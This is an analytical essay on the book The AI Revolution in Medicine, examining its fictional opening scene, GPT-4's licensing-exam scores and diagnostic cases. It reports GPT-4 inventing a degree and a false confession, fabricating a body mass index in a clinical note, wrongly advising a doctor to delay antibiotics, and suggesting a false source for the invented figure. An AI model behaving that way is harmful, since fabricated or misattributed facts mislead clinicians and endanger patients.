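# The AI Revolution in Medicine on GPT-4's clinical reasoning and medical exam results

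## The book and its opening scene of a doctor consulting GPT-4

*The AI Revolution in Medicine* by Peter Lee, Carey Goldberg and Isaac Kohane came out in April 2023, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, the language model it describes. GPT-4 learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and can, as a result, hold a conversation on almost anything. Lee says it had no specialised medical training. Still, the three writers had spent months asking it medical questions before its public release, and they argue that it will change nearly every part of health care. Their evidence for its medical ability includes the book's opening scene, an invented account of a hospital doctor using GPT-4. They also present its score on questions from the US medical licensing exam, its handling of diagnostic cases, and Lee's attempts to find out whether it understands what it writes.

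### Three authors and two companies

Lee once ran the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University. When he wrote the book, he was corporate vice president for research at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. At a 2023 talk for Harvard's Countway Library, he recalled that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him about the secret model, then code-named Davinci3, at the end of the summer of 2022. The two companies wanted to know what it would mean for health care. Lee held thousands of chat sessions with it, and by the autumn he had decided that he didn't know enough medicine to do the job alone.

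So Lee called Kohane, a paediatric endocrinologist who chairs the biomedical informatics department at Harvard Medical School. Kohane had written a doctorate on artificial intelligence in the 1980s and had heard big promises before. In Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, a 2025 podcast series that reunites the book's three authors, he describes being torn between his respect for Lee and a story that sounded like science fiction, about something he had thought was thirty years away. He was won over when he tried the model. The push for a book came a little later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, GPT-4's weaker predecessor, in November 2022. Within days, a delighted colleague who ran a clinic wrote to Lee that the receptionist was using it to write after-visit notes to patients. Lee and Kohane knew how readily these models made things up, and thought somebody should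 explain what the technology could and couldn't do.

Kohane suggested bringing in Goldberg because he feared that he and Lee would write something hopelessly academic. She had covered medicine and science for decades and had just left her job as Bloomberg's Boston bureau chief. She edited the whole book, cutting paragraphs and sometimes pages from both men's drafts. She also took the patient's point of view, which is the subject of the chapter she wrote, chapter 5. For a while Lee and Kohane had access to GPT-4 and she did not. She said at the Countway talk that her main feeling then was that she had heard enough about inaccuracies and just wanted to use it. Lee wrote chapters 1 to 3 and Kohane chapter 4. The opening scene carries no byline, but on the podcast Lee credits it to Goldberg, working with Kohane.

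The AI Revolution in Medicine states at the front that neither Harvard Medical School, Microsoft nor OpenAI had any editorial control over it. Lee told the Countway audience that Microsoft's publicity staff hated the project, and that he had worried readers would take the book for a sales pitch. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but Microsoft and OpenAI were involved in other ways. Altman wrote the foreword, and Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, supplied praise for the cover. Lee describes his investigation as an assignment from both companies and openly says that Microsoft, which bought the clinical documentation firm Nuance in 2021, sees hospital paperwork as a business opportunity. The companies also decided who could try the model, so until March 2023 nobody outside a small invited group could repeat the book's tests. Davinci3, which supplies some of the book's most striking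 dialogue, never became public in that form.

### First shots, and a degree that never existed

Most of the book's evidence consists of the authors' conversations with GPT-4, printed with comments. A language model usually gives a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, and OpenAI's chat window had a button for asking again, so an author could keep pressing it and print the best answer. Lee compares this to giving a job candidate several tries at the same interview question. He writes that the authors mostly kept the model's first answer, the "first shot", and left their prompts as typed, including spelling mistakes. According to the note at the front, they often shortened the responses but never otherwise altered them.

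This rules out one kind of cherry-picking, but Lee could still choose from thousands of sessions, and the book gives no count of the ones that went badly. Shortening the transcripts could also remove mistakes. A printed conversation therefore shows that GPT-4 did something once, but not how often it would do it again.

The book does report failures. The best known is in chapter 1, where Lee asks about metformin, a common diabetes drug, and gets several sensible answers. He then asks Davinci3 how it learned so much about metformin. It replies that it has a master's degree in public health, has volunteered with diabetes charities and has diabetes in the family. When he objects, Davinci3 answers that it was "just messing around, trying to sound impressive" and had looked the drug up on Google like anyone else.

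Researchers call a false statement like this, which a model makes up and presents as fact, a hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement explains that the underlying model learned to predict the next word in documents, and that its training text contained both right and wrong statements. People who know a lot about metformin tend to mention a degree or a diabetic relative when asked why, so Davinci3 produced a likely answer, but nothing in the process required it to be true. The confession looks invented too, because the model had drawn on its training and not on a Google search. The public version of GPT-4 handled the same question properly, describing its training data and saying that its knowledge stopped at September 2021.

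Chapter 2 describes a more worrying fabrication than the made-up degree. Lee gives Davinci3 the transcript of a clinic visit by a 20-year-old runner with an eating disorder and asks for the doctor's note. The note lists a body mass index of 14.8, though nobody in the transcript mentions her weight. The error is hard to notice because at her height the figure works out to about 89 pounds, which is believable for such a patient. Lee reports that the released GPT-4 did not repeat this error but made similar ones elsewhere.

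Lee also passes over several mismatches between GPT-4's citations and his own footnotes. He asks GPT-4 for statistics on the burden of paperwork, receives four with sources, and adds footnotes that he describes as linking to the studies in question. For the time nurses spend on documentation, GPT-4 cited a 2019 study in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, but Lee's footnote leads to a paper in *Applied Clinical Informatics*. GPT-4 dated a nurses' association survey to 2020, but the footnote points to one from 2022. A *Health Affairs* paper that GPT-4 placed in 2016 appeared in April 2017. Perhaps Lee looked for the sources and used the closest matches he could find. Either way, the book's opening scene depends on a doctor relying on a reference, and a doctor who relied on these would have trouble.

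### Kristen Chan's shift

In the opening scene, Juan Alvarez, a young man with cystic fibrosis, is gasping for breath, with a heart rate above 160 and a blood pressure of 80 over 50. Kristen Chan, a second-year resident (a doctor still in specialist training), calls for help. The team gives him saline and drugs to raise his blood pressure and strengthen his heartbeat, but nothing works. Chan opens a GPT-4 app on her phone. She tells it that Alvarez isn't responding and that his chart shows recent treatment for a blood infection in a Phase II study (a mid-stage drug trial) of norfloxacin. She doesn't know what is happening or what to do.

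The app instantly cites a recent paper from that study, in which 5 percent of patients on the drug had a drop in white blood cells. Alvarez's own counts have fallen over his last three blood draws. The paper found that G-CSF, a drug that raises white cell counts, reversed the drop, and Chan could consider it. She works out for herself that Alvarez, without white cells, has caught an infection that sent him into sepsis, a life-threatening reaction in which the body damages its own organs. She phones the pharmacy for G-CSF, then asks the app to show her the article and has GPT-4 summarise it. The summary matches its earlier answer. She gives the infusion and watches Alvarez leave for intensive care. When she mutters that she hopes it works, the app responds with consoling words. Readers never find out whether Alvarez lives.

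Alvarez needs another, more expensive antibiotic, so GPT-4 writes a 300-word justification for his insurer that draws on seven studies. Chan moves on to Daria Frolova, who is 62 and has had myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, for twelve years. It has come back for the third time, and nivolumab, which Chan counts among the state-of-the-art treatments, has not helped. GPT-4 suggests a trial of another drug, cetuximab. A senior cancer nurse asks for a summary of the research, and GPT-4 replies that of 30 patients, eight report remissions and seven partial remissions, with one serious haemorrhage. For the rest of the shift, GPT-4 does routine work. It writes discharge letters and instructions in Portuguese, searches patients' charts for overdue tests, and gives Chan some advice on her own health as she leaves the building.

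### Could GPT-4 have done this?

*The AI Revolution in Medicine* calls the scene "pure fiction" but claims in the same sentence that everything in it is "well within the documented current capabilities" of GPT-4, and it repeats the claim when the scene ends. "Documented" is an odd word to use, because outside OpenAI and Microsoft there was hardly any documentation yet beyond the authors' own transcripts. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the blogger Philip Greenspun, a friend of two of the authors, notes that Lee's epilogue gives 16 March as the date they finished the book. Lee described the writing differently on the Microsoft Research podcast two years later, saying that because GPT-4 was still a secret when they wrote, "we had to speculate."

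Transcripts in chapter 2 give good support for the clerical half of Chan's day. In them, GPT-4 writes a justification for an insurer, turns a clinic visit into a letter to the patient, and summarises a 2,500-word research paper it was given. The emergency requires much more, because the app has to hear Chan, find a recent paper and read a patient's chart.

Processing the doctor's speech is the easy part. OpenAI's public release accepted and produced only text, but any smartphone could already turn speech into text and read a reply aloud. The Associated Press (2023) reported in February that Microsoft was putting its new Bing chatbot into a phone app.

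The recent paper is harder to explain. GPT-4 on its own knew very little about anything after September 2021, a limit that appears in the book's metformin exchange. Asked about a newer study, it could at best have admitted ignorance and at worst have invented one. But a version with web search existed. GeekWire quoted Microsoft's confirmation that the Bing chatbot had been running on an early GPT-4 for five weeks before the release, and *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) reported on 16 March that the waiting list had all but vanished. ChatGPT got web browsing later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* announcement offered a browser to a small group of testers later that month, and Fortune (2023) described how the company launched browsing in June, quickly withdrew it, and tried again in the autumn. So in March 2023 a doctor could plausibly have found a new paper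 with GPT-4's help, if she used Bing and it could access the journal's text.

The claim fails because GPT-4 at release had no connection to hospital records. Chan never tells the app about Alvarez's falling blood counts, so it must have retrieved them from his chart. She could have pasted the chart in, but the standard version accepted only 8,192 tokens (fragments of words), about twelve pages by OpenAI's conversion, and a man with a lifelong lung disease has a much longer chart. Greenspun mentions a neighbour, a primary care doctor, who used ChatGPT every day in 2023 but couldn't feed it his institution's patient records. The scene is also inconsistent, because the hospital's administrators do not condone the use of GPT-4, yet the app on Chan's phone has access to blood results from the past two days. Later in the shift she has copied other patients' charts onto her phone, which would solve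 the technical problem but would mean giving identifiable medical records to software her employer has not approved.

Software makers later built something like what the scene needs, using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a large store of documents, such as a patient's record, and adds the relevant pieces to the prompt before the model answers. Seth Hain, who leads research and development at the medical records company Epic, described on the podcast how it worked for drafting text from charts and called it somewhat brittle. Lee responded that when he was writing the book, he "did not conceive of RAG at all." The prologue was a decent forecast of a product that nobody had yet built, although the authors presented it as a description of one that existed.

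### The medicine

The clinical details are less plausible than the technical ones. GPT-4's first sentence in the scene describes norfloxacin as an experimental antibiotic, but US regulators approved it in 1986, and its American maker stopped selling it there in 2014. A Phase II study can test an old drug for a new use, so the trial is possible, but a blood infection would be a strange choice because norfloxacin reaches only low levels in the blood. Doctors used it mainly for urinary tract infections.

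The treatment matters more. G-CSF prompts the bone marrow to make and release white cells, but a useful rise usually takes a day or more, often several, and Alvarez has minutes or hours. The guidelines in force when the book appeared came from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group of intensive care specialists. They recommend that a patient in septic shock get antibiotics immediately, ideally within one hour of recognition, along with intravenous fluids and a drug such as norepinephrine to maintain blood pressure. Chan's team gives the fluids and the pressure drugs, but nobody gives an antibiotic effective against the new infection or takes a blood culture to identify it. An antibiotic is next mentioned only after Alvarez has left for intensive care, in a form for his insurer. Doctors do sometimes give G-CSF to very sick patients with low white counts, but alongside antibiotics.

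Chan's check could not have caught this. The AI Revolution in Medicine stresses that she and her colleagues double-check GPT-4 before acting. She does open the study, but she has GPT-4 summarise it for her, so much of her reassurance comes from the system she is checking. Even if she had read the paper carefully, she would have learned only whether G-CSF raises white counts in patients on norfloxacin, which would not have answered her question about what to do first for a man in shock.

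Frolova has myeloma, but the summary the nurse receives concerns patients with "genetically similar melanoma", an unrelated skin cancer. The drugs don't fit myeloma either. Nivolumab is a standard treatment for melanoma but was never one for myeloma, and cetuximab is for cancers of the bowel and of the head and neck. The writers most likely mixed up the two similar words, at least in part of the scene. They invented GPT-4's lines, so the error is not evidence about GPT-4. Still, the nurse responds to news about the wrong cancer by squeezing the patient's hand. A Harvard physician and a veteran medical journalist also missed the error, in a book that warns repeatedly about plausible errors in fluent text. The summary also reports how patients in a running trial are doing "so far", although trial teams generally keep such results to themselves until they publish.

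In an early review, *New Book Contemplates How Generative AI Will Serve Man* (2023), Shaywitz, a physician who lectures in Kohane's department, discussed the authors' reactions to GPT-4 at length but did not mention the prologue. Greenspun, another early reviewer, went through several chapters and did not discuss the scene either.

### What doctors do with it now

Chan's habit of consulting a chatbot without her hospital's approval was the first part of the scene to come true. By the time of the Countway talk in spring 2023, an immunologist had told Kohane that he was asking ChatGPT for a second opinion on his patients' workups. Two years later, Kohane described doctors as "accessing these things all the time" on their smartphones while their hospitals reviewed each official use slowly and carefully. He had become less worried about hallucinations in this setting because error rates had come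 down and, in his account, doctors mostly use the models to jog their memory and then judge the answer themselves.

Sara Murray, the chief health AI officer at the University of California, San Francisco, told the podcast that she gives complex cases to ChatGPT during ward rounds. She explains how she is thinking about the patient and asks whether there is anything else. She finds its ideas "sometimes useful and sometimes not but often useful", and works the good ones into the discussion. Chan had no plan and acted on the only one she was offered. Murray's approach is much safer because she already has a diagnosis in mind and is checking for what she has missed, so a bad suggestion takes only a minute of her time.

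The most visible change since 2023 has been software that listens to the consultation and drafts the notes. Kohane said he had not seen doctors adopt any technology faster, even though hospitals have to pay for it and early studies did not find that it clearly saved time. Doctors like it because they can look at the patient instead of the screen. Hospitals have bought these tools and set rules for them, but they have not done the same for doctors consulting AI on their own phones at the bedside. Goldberg, who had invented such a consultation for the book's opening scene, told Lee she was troubled to hear a senior doctor describe the same thing. If it helps, she asked, shouldn't hospitals be arranging for everyone to do it?

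## The US medical licensing exam result

Lee's main evidence that GPT-4 knows medicine is its performance on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the three-step exam that doctors must pass to practise in the US. In chapter 1, he writes that GPT-4 answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly when he and his colleagues gave it "a full battery of USMLE problems". Some press reports credited the figure to Kohane, who did not write that chapter.

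Lee doesn't say which test questions he used, how many there were, how he worded the prompts, or whether he left out the questions that come with X-rays and photographs. He also doesn't say whether Davinci3 or the finished GPT-4 took the test. The live exam questions are confidential, so he presumably used practice questions, which come from many publishers and vary in difficulty.

Lee, Bubeck and Petro (2023) repeated the figure in *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine at the end of March, again without any test data. Beside it, they cite a book chapter about the exam from 2021, before GPT-4 existed. In one caption, they go further and state that GPT-4 gets "almost all written questions" right. All three worked for Microsoft or Nuance, and they acknowledge their bias as employees of the companies behind GPT-4.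 The journal listed Kohane as a guest editor of the AI series in which the article appeared.

### The girl with swollen legs

Lee prints one exam question in full. A mother brings her 12-year-old daughter to the emergency department because the girl's legs have been swelling for a week. The girl noticed blood in her urine the day before, and a week ago she had a sore throat that kept her off school. Her blood pressure is 136 over 84, which is high for her age, and her urine contains protein and blood. The candidate must choose which of five laboratory results is most likely to be abnormal: bleeding time, red cell count, C3, immunoglobulin A (IgA) or rheumatoid factor.

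The answer is C3. Blood and protein in the urine suggest inflammation in the glomeruli, the kidney's filters. Inflamed kidneys also retain salt and water, which explains the swelling and high blood pressure. After a sore throat, the most likely cause is acute poststreptococcal glomerulonephritis. In this disease, antibodies against streptococcus form clumps with bacterial material. The clumps lodge in the filters and activate complement, a group of blood proteins that help destroy microbes. This uses up C3, one of these proteins, so its level in the blood falls.

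Three of the other options are easy to dismiss. Bleeding time measures how well platelets plug a wound, and nothing suggests that hers are faulty. She has lost far too little blood to lower her red cell count. Rheumatoid factor mainly helps doctors diagnose rheumatoid arthritis, and she has no joint pain. IgA is more plausible because another kidney disease, IgA nephropathy, can also cause bloody urine after a sore throat. But IgA nephropathy usually appears within a day or two of the infection, while the streptococcal disease takes one to three weeks. The timing in the question doesn't quite fit the streptococcal disease, since the swelling seems to have begun at about the same time as the sore throat. Still, marked swelling with high blood pressure fits it better than IgA nephropathy, and many patients with IgA nephropathy have normal IgA in their blood.

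GPT-4 picked C3. Its explanation identifies the disease, which the question doesn't name, and says that it "is associated with" low C3. The printed explanation states only this association, though Lee sees flashes of reasoning about cause and effect in it. GPT-4's longer answer in the journal article is better because it describes how the disease uses up C3 and goes through all five options. But it also contains a mistake. It suggests that the girl's red cell count might be slightly raised by "hemoconcentration" (thickening of the blood), although GPT-4 had explained a few sentences earlier that she was retaining fluid, which would be more likely to dilute her blood. An examiner would give either answer full marks, since only the letter counts.

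The journal article calls this a "sample problem". The exam's organisers post free booklets of sample questions online, such as USMLE's *Step 3 Sample Test Questions* (2023), which has 137 questions and an answer key. The question about the girl has the same layout and phrasing, but neither Lee's chapter nor the article names its source. The source matters because GPT-4 might get a question right from memory if the question and its answer were in its training text. Researchers call this test contamination.

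### A documented test

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reported a far more careful test in the same month as the journal article. Four of its five authors worked at Microsoft and one at OpenAI, so they were hardly independent, but they reported the details that Lee left out. They used two sets of official practice questions. The first was 2,173 self-assessment questions that the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam, sells to students. The second was the free sample exam, with 376 questions.

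The researchers gave GPT-4 each question in two ways. The zero-shot prompt contained only the question and its options, while the five-shot prompt began with five other questions from the same set and their correct answers. Both required GPT-4 to answer immediately with a single letter. On the sample exam, they also asked it to think step by step, which made no difference.

| Percent correct | GPT-4, five-shot | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-3.5, five-shot | GPT-3.5, zero-shot |
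|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessments | 86.65 | 83.76 | 53.61 | 49.10 |
| Sample exam | 86.70 | 84.31 | 58.78 | 56.91 |

Candidates need roughly 60 percent to pass. GPT-4 passed easily and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell just short. But none of GPT-4's averages reaches 90 percent. (The paper's introduction labels the five-shot averages as zero-shot, which makes the simpler test look slightly better than it was.)

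Lee may have based his figure of more than 90 percent on a different set of questions or an earlier version of GPT-4. The version in this test couldn't see images, so he may have counted only questions without them, but its best average on those was 89.5 percent. Nori and colleagues also tested GPT-4-base, the model before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. It usually did a few points better, but its scores on the three steps still work out to between 87 and 89 percent overall. Lee may also have used easier questions. GPT-4 got 90.7 percent on the Step 3 part of the sample exam with five examples, and about 93 percent on the professional medicine questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark that draws on USMLE practice material. Lee could therefore have obtained his result honestly, but it is probably a few points too high as a description of the whole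 exam.

His claim that GPT-4 is dramatic progress is better supported. His baseline is *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (2023), in which Tiffany Kung and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored at or near the passing mark. Nori and colleagues quote ChatGPT's results on the sample exam as 55.1, 59.1 and 60.9 percent for the three steps. Those figures leave out questions with images and questions where ChatGPT didn't settle on an answer. GPT-4 scored 80.7, 81.7 and 89.8 percent without examples in its prompt, and no such questions were left out.

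GPT-4 even did well on questions about images it had no access to. About one question in seven referred to a photograph, scan or chart, and GPT-4 got between 68 and 80 percent of these right, depending on the set and the prompt. One described a man with ten years of heartburn after late or spicy meals and referred to a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 correctly chose the most common cause of acid reflux and wrote that the history was enough to answer the question. That is sensible reasoning, and a good student short of time might do the same. It also means that a candidate can earn many of these marks without interpreting the images.

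Nori and colleagues also measured GPT-4's calibration, meaning how closely the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 96 percent, it was right 93 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55 percent of the time at a similar probability. This improvement is impressive and could help doctors decide which answers to double-check. However, the researchers could measure calibration only on multiple-choice questions. Someone chatting with GPT-4 sees no probabilities, and Davinci3 had claimed to have a master's degree without expressing any doubt.

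### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so Nori and colleagues tested for contamination indirectly. They gave GPT-4 the first half of each question, asked it to continue, and compared its text with the real second half. A model that reproduces the wording almost exactly has very likely memorised it. On SQuAD 2.0, a well-known set of reading comprehension questions, GPT-4 produced a 99 percent match 17 percent of the time, but on the exam questions it never produced even a 50 percent match.

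The method can show that a model has memorised a question, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't show the model has never seen it. GPT-4 could have learned the right answer from a student's paraphrase on a forum without being able to recite the original. The researchers add that contamination is unlikely because the exam materials were behind a paywall, but only the self-assessments were. Their appendix gives public web addresses for the sample exam.

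If GPT-4 had memorised the free questions, it should have done noticeably better on them than on the paid ones, but its averages on the two sets were almost identical. GPT-3.5 did about five points better on the free set. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the sets may differ in difficulty and students discuss the paid questions online too. Still, memorisation probably explains little of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5.

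### What a pass is worth

Medical boards rely on this exam to keep incompetent people out of the profession, so one can fairly ask why a high score should count for less when a model gets it. Answering the questions takes more than recall. In one from the Step 3 booklet, a fully alert man refuses an amputation, and the candidate must decide whether to respect his wishes or go to his sons, an ethics department or the courts. Others require interpreting clinical trial results. A model that failed such questions would be a poor source of medical advice. The exam is also an inexpensive and consistent way to compare models.

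Medical boards require years of supervised work with patients as well as passing exam scores. Step 3 also includes 13 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a patient over time, and Nori and colleagues did not test GPT-4 on these. In the questions, exam writers have already done some of the hardest work for the candidate. They supply the patient's history, choose the tests and include the correct answer among the options.

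In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a large collection of licensing exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, writing out their reasoning first. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, dropped from 58 correct answers to 33, and Llama 3.3 dropped from 55 to 29. Two models trained to reason at length did much better, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 63 to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54.

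Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the original question should answer the altered one just as well, so the drop suggests that models partly match familiar patterns. This is plausible, but the change also makes the questions harder. Under the exam's instructions, several options may be partly correct and candidates must pick the best. Once the best option is removed, they have to decide whether the second best is good enough to count, and the researchers had no doctors answer the altered questions for comparison. The sample was also small, and GPT-4o's true drop could be anywhere from about 28 to 51 percentage points. Even so, GPT-4o lost almost half its correct answers, which is too many for awkward wording alone to explain. The reasoning models lost fewer, which suggests that training can fix at least some of the problem.

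Lee expects most people who use GPT-4 to have no medical education, and he shows it rewriting its answer about the girl in plain language. But her mother would not have had the urine results or the blood pressure reading. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people have to describe the problem themselves. In this Oxford-led trial, 1,298 British adults read short descriptions of an illness, written as if it were their own, and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

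When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent. The group without a chatbot did equally well on the level of care and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

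Users left important details out of their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. Across the whole trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but many users didn't include it in their final answer. They had to pick it out from other suggestions, most of which were wrong. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

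Bean and colleagues then tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while the people using it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. The participants weren't ill, and a frightened patient might give more or less detail. The models date from 2024. Newer ones are better, and their questions to users may be better too, but a higher exam score alone is not a good reason to expect them to help patients more.

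By 2026 the leading models' scores on medical licensing exams were nearly perfect, according to Bean and colleagues, so Lee's "more than 90 percent" would now be unremarkable. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that models also do well on multiple-choice questions from specialist exams, but less well on complex medical reasoning. In November they published a benchmark that researchers can regenerate with new questions, which should make it much harder for a model to succeed by recalling memorized answers.

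## GPT-4's reasoning on diagnostic cases

Exam questions list the possible answers, but a doctor has to come up with the possible diagnoses, known as a differential diagnosis, then decide which tests to order and whether to start treatment before the results arrive. Lee writes that GPT-4 "sometimes shines the brightest" at this kind of problem-solving. He and Kohane support the claim with cases of their own, three of which are detailed enough to check.

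### The woman with abdominal pain

Lee opens chapter 2 with a 45-year-old woman who comes to the emergency department after three days of abdominal pain, nausea and vomiting. Her temperature is 101.5°F, her heart rate is 110 and her blood pressure is 100 over 60. The lower right side of her abdomen is tender and her white cell count is high. Her lactate is 4.0 millimoles per litre, about twice the upper limit of normal. Lactate can build up when tissues are short of oxygen, so in a patient with an infection, a level this high may mean that her circulation is failing.

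GPT-4 first suggests appendicitis or another abdominal infection or inflammation, then adds that a twisted ovary or an ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb) could cause similar symptoms. This is a sensible list. The doctor had been about to order a CT scan, but takes the mention of pregnancy as a reason to avoid radiation. GPT-4 recommends an ultrasound instead, followed by CT if the ultrasound is inconclusive. That would be good advice for a pregnant patient. But a urine or blood test would quickly show whether she was pregnant, and neither the doctor nor GPT-4 mentions one. If she wasn't, CT would be the better scan, because ultrasound often fails to show an adult's appendix.

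The doctor then asks whether to start meropenem, a powerful antibiotic, right away. GPT-4 replies that the diagnosis should be confirmed first, because unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistance, and that "it may be prudent to wait" if the diagnosis is uncertain. The doctor concedes, "I guess you're right."

The doctor was right the first time. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines call for antibiotics within an hour when sepsis is highly likely, even if the patient is not in shock, and allow up to three hours for tests only when it is less likely. This woman's blood pressure isn't low enough to count as shock, but her fever, fast pulse, white count, tender abdomen and lactate make sepsis very likely. GPT-4 treats doubt about which infection she has as doubt about whether she has one. The risk of resistance that it cites would have been a good reason to suggest a narrower drug than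 meropenem. Its answer doesn't mention sepsis or suggest intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a call to a surgeon.

GPT-4 did hedge, and waiting twenty minutes for an ultrasound would probably do no harm, but in a busy emergency department the wait could be hours. Lee doesn't comment on the medicine. He remarks on how polite GPT-4 is, and introduces the chapter's conversations as examples of a partner that improves people's performance, but in this one a doctor with a good plan gave it up after consulting GPT-4. The book's invented opening scene also leaves out early antibiotics, so the authors may not have been looking for this mistake.

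### Kohane's newborn

Kohane's best-known case is a baby he saw years earlier, when hospital nursery staff called him in because they couldn't tell whether the child was a boy or a girl. He describes it in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Revolution in Medicine with Dr. Isaac Kohane*, a 2023 podcast interview. The baby had a phallus with a hole at its base, and Kohane could not feel any testes. He gave GPT-4 these findings and asked what it would do next. It proposed imaging and then hormone tests, and he supplied each result. It ended with a genetic diagnosis of 11-hydroxylase deficiency, a form of congenital adrenal hyperplasia.

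In this disease the adrenal glands lack an enzyme they need to make cortisol. The body responds by stimulating the glands more, and the raw materials they can't turn into cortisol become male hormones instead. A girl exposed to these hormones before birth can have ovaries and a uterus but genitals that look partly or wholly male, which is why the missing testes are an important clue.

Business Insider's *The newest version of ChatGPT passed the US medical licensing exam* (2023) called congenital adrenal hyperplasia a 1 in 100,000 condition. That figure fits the 11-hydroxylase form, but the disease as a whole affects roughly one baby in 15,000, most of whom lack a different enzyme, 21-hydroxylase. Either number makes the diagnosis sound harder than it was. Very few babies have ambiguous genitals, but among those who do and have no testes that a doctor can feel, congenital adrenal hyperplasia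 is the most likely diagnosis. Paediatricians learn to consider it first because the common form can kill a baby within weeks through loss of salt. The difficult part was telling the rare form from the common one, which requires the right hormone tests. Kohane said he would be surprised if one in 100 random doctors could do it, and he may well be right. A fairer comparison would be with paediatric endocrinologists, who diagnose these conditions as part of their job.

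Kohane told the Countway Library audience that Davinci3, the model he used, had given an answer he thought was wrong, though he didn't specify the medical point. When he objected, it responded with a rare reason why the answer might be right. He conceded that this was possible but said his own explanation was more probable, and its next reply agreed. Kohane missed these arguments after OpenAI made the model more agreeable, and two years later he told the Microsoft Research podcast that they had made him trust it more. But in the Cognitive Revolution interview, he gave the model's arguing as a reason for human supervision, because it might keep defending a wrong answer. An expert can enjoy such an argument because he can tell which side is right, but the doctor in Lee's abdominal case couldn't, or at least didn't.

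The newborn case alarmed Kohane as much as it impressed him. Millions of families would soon have access to this expertise, he wrote, and he could not see how anyone could "guarantee or certify that GPT-4's advice would be safe or effective". In chapter 4 he considers a clinical trial, the usual way to certify a drug, and concludes that it isn't suited to GPT-4. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a conversation that starts with a cough can end up anywhere in medicine, and that the model keeps changing. A result from Boston might not hold in a hospital with different patients. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, suggested giving GPT-4 to one population and not another, then comparing their health. Kohane replied that this would take thousands or hundreds of thousands of patients, and that people in the comparison group would probably use GPT-4 anyway.

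He also rejects qualifying GPT-4 by examination, as if it were a trainee doctor. Examiners can assume that a human candidate has common sense and understands what patients care about, but they can't assume this of GPT-4. Someone with cancer, for example, might prefer a better chance of being well for a wedding in six months to a better chance of living an extra year. Kohane settles on using GPT-4 as a partner whose work a doctor checks, hence the chapter's title, "Trust but Verify".

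### "Better than many doctors I've observed"

That is Kohane's answer in the book to how well GPT-4 performs clinically, and he says he is stunned to give it. The line spread quickly. The Marginal Revolution blog post *GPT-4 Does the Medical Rounds* repeated it from a review by the cardiologist Eric Topol and remarked that the review offered little more information.

Kohane said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that he had put "literally hundreds of different scenarios" to GPT-4, and that only a few made it into the book. He doesn't report how many it got right. He also didn't give the same cases to a group of doctors, so he is comparing GPT-4 with doctors he remembers. He has seen a great many doctors, and his judgement is worth something, but he usually knew the answer when he asked the question, and he said that GPT-4 gives more intelligent answers to people who ask more intelligent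 questions.

The verdict is also more modest than it sounds. Kohane told the interviewer that GPT-4 could bring the weaker half of doctors much closer to the stronger half. He writes in the book that GPT-4 cannot be used in medical settings "without direct human supervision" for the foreseeable future. Robert Wachter, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, tried GPT-4 on a series of very hard cases and rated its reasoning as that of a very good medical resident, "not quite expert".

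Another of Kohane's tests was stronger than the newborn case. He helps run the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a group of hospitals that investigate patients nobody else can diagnose. He described one such patient to GPT-4, listed the patient's mutated genes, and asked which was responsible. It picked the gene that his colleagues had identified through laboratory work, partly in fruit flies. They had not published the result, so GPT-4 could not have read the answer. Still, this was a single success, and GPT-4 was choosing from a short list of genes. Kohane gave the number as ten in the Countway talk and five in the podcast interview.

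### Checking Meg's note

Lee demonstrates verification on Davinci3's note about Meg, the runner with the invented body mass index of 14.8. He opens a separate session of GPT-4, supplies the transcript and the note, and asks for any facts in the note that don't appear explicitly in the transcript. He uses a fresh session because GPT-4 seems to have trouble acknowledging its mistakes in the conversation where it made them.

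GPT-4 flags the body mass index, which Lee counts as a success. But it writes that the figure "is calculated from her weight and height" and was never mentioned aloud, and it recommends adding that the number comes from the clinician's measurement or estimate. A doctor who followed this advice would keep the invented number and give it a false source.

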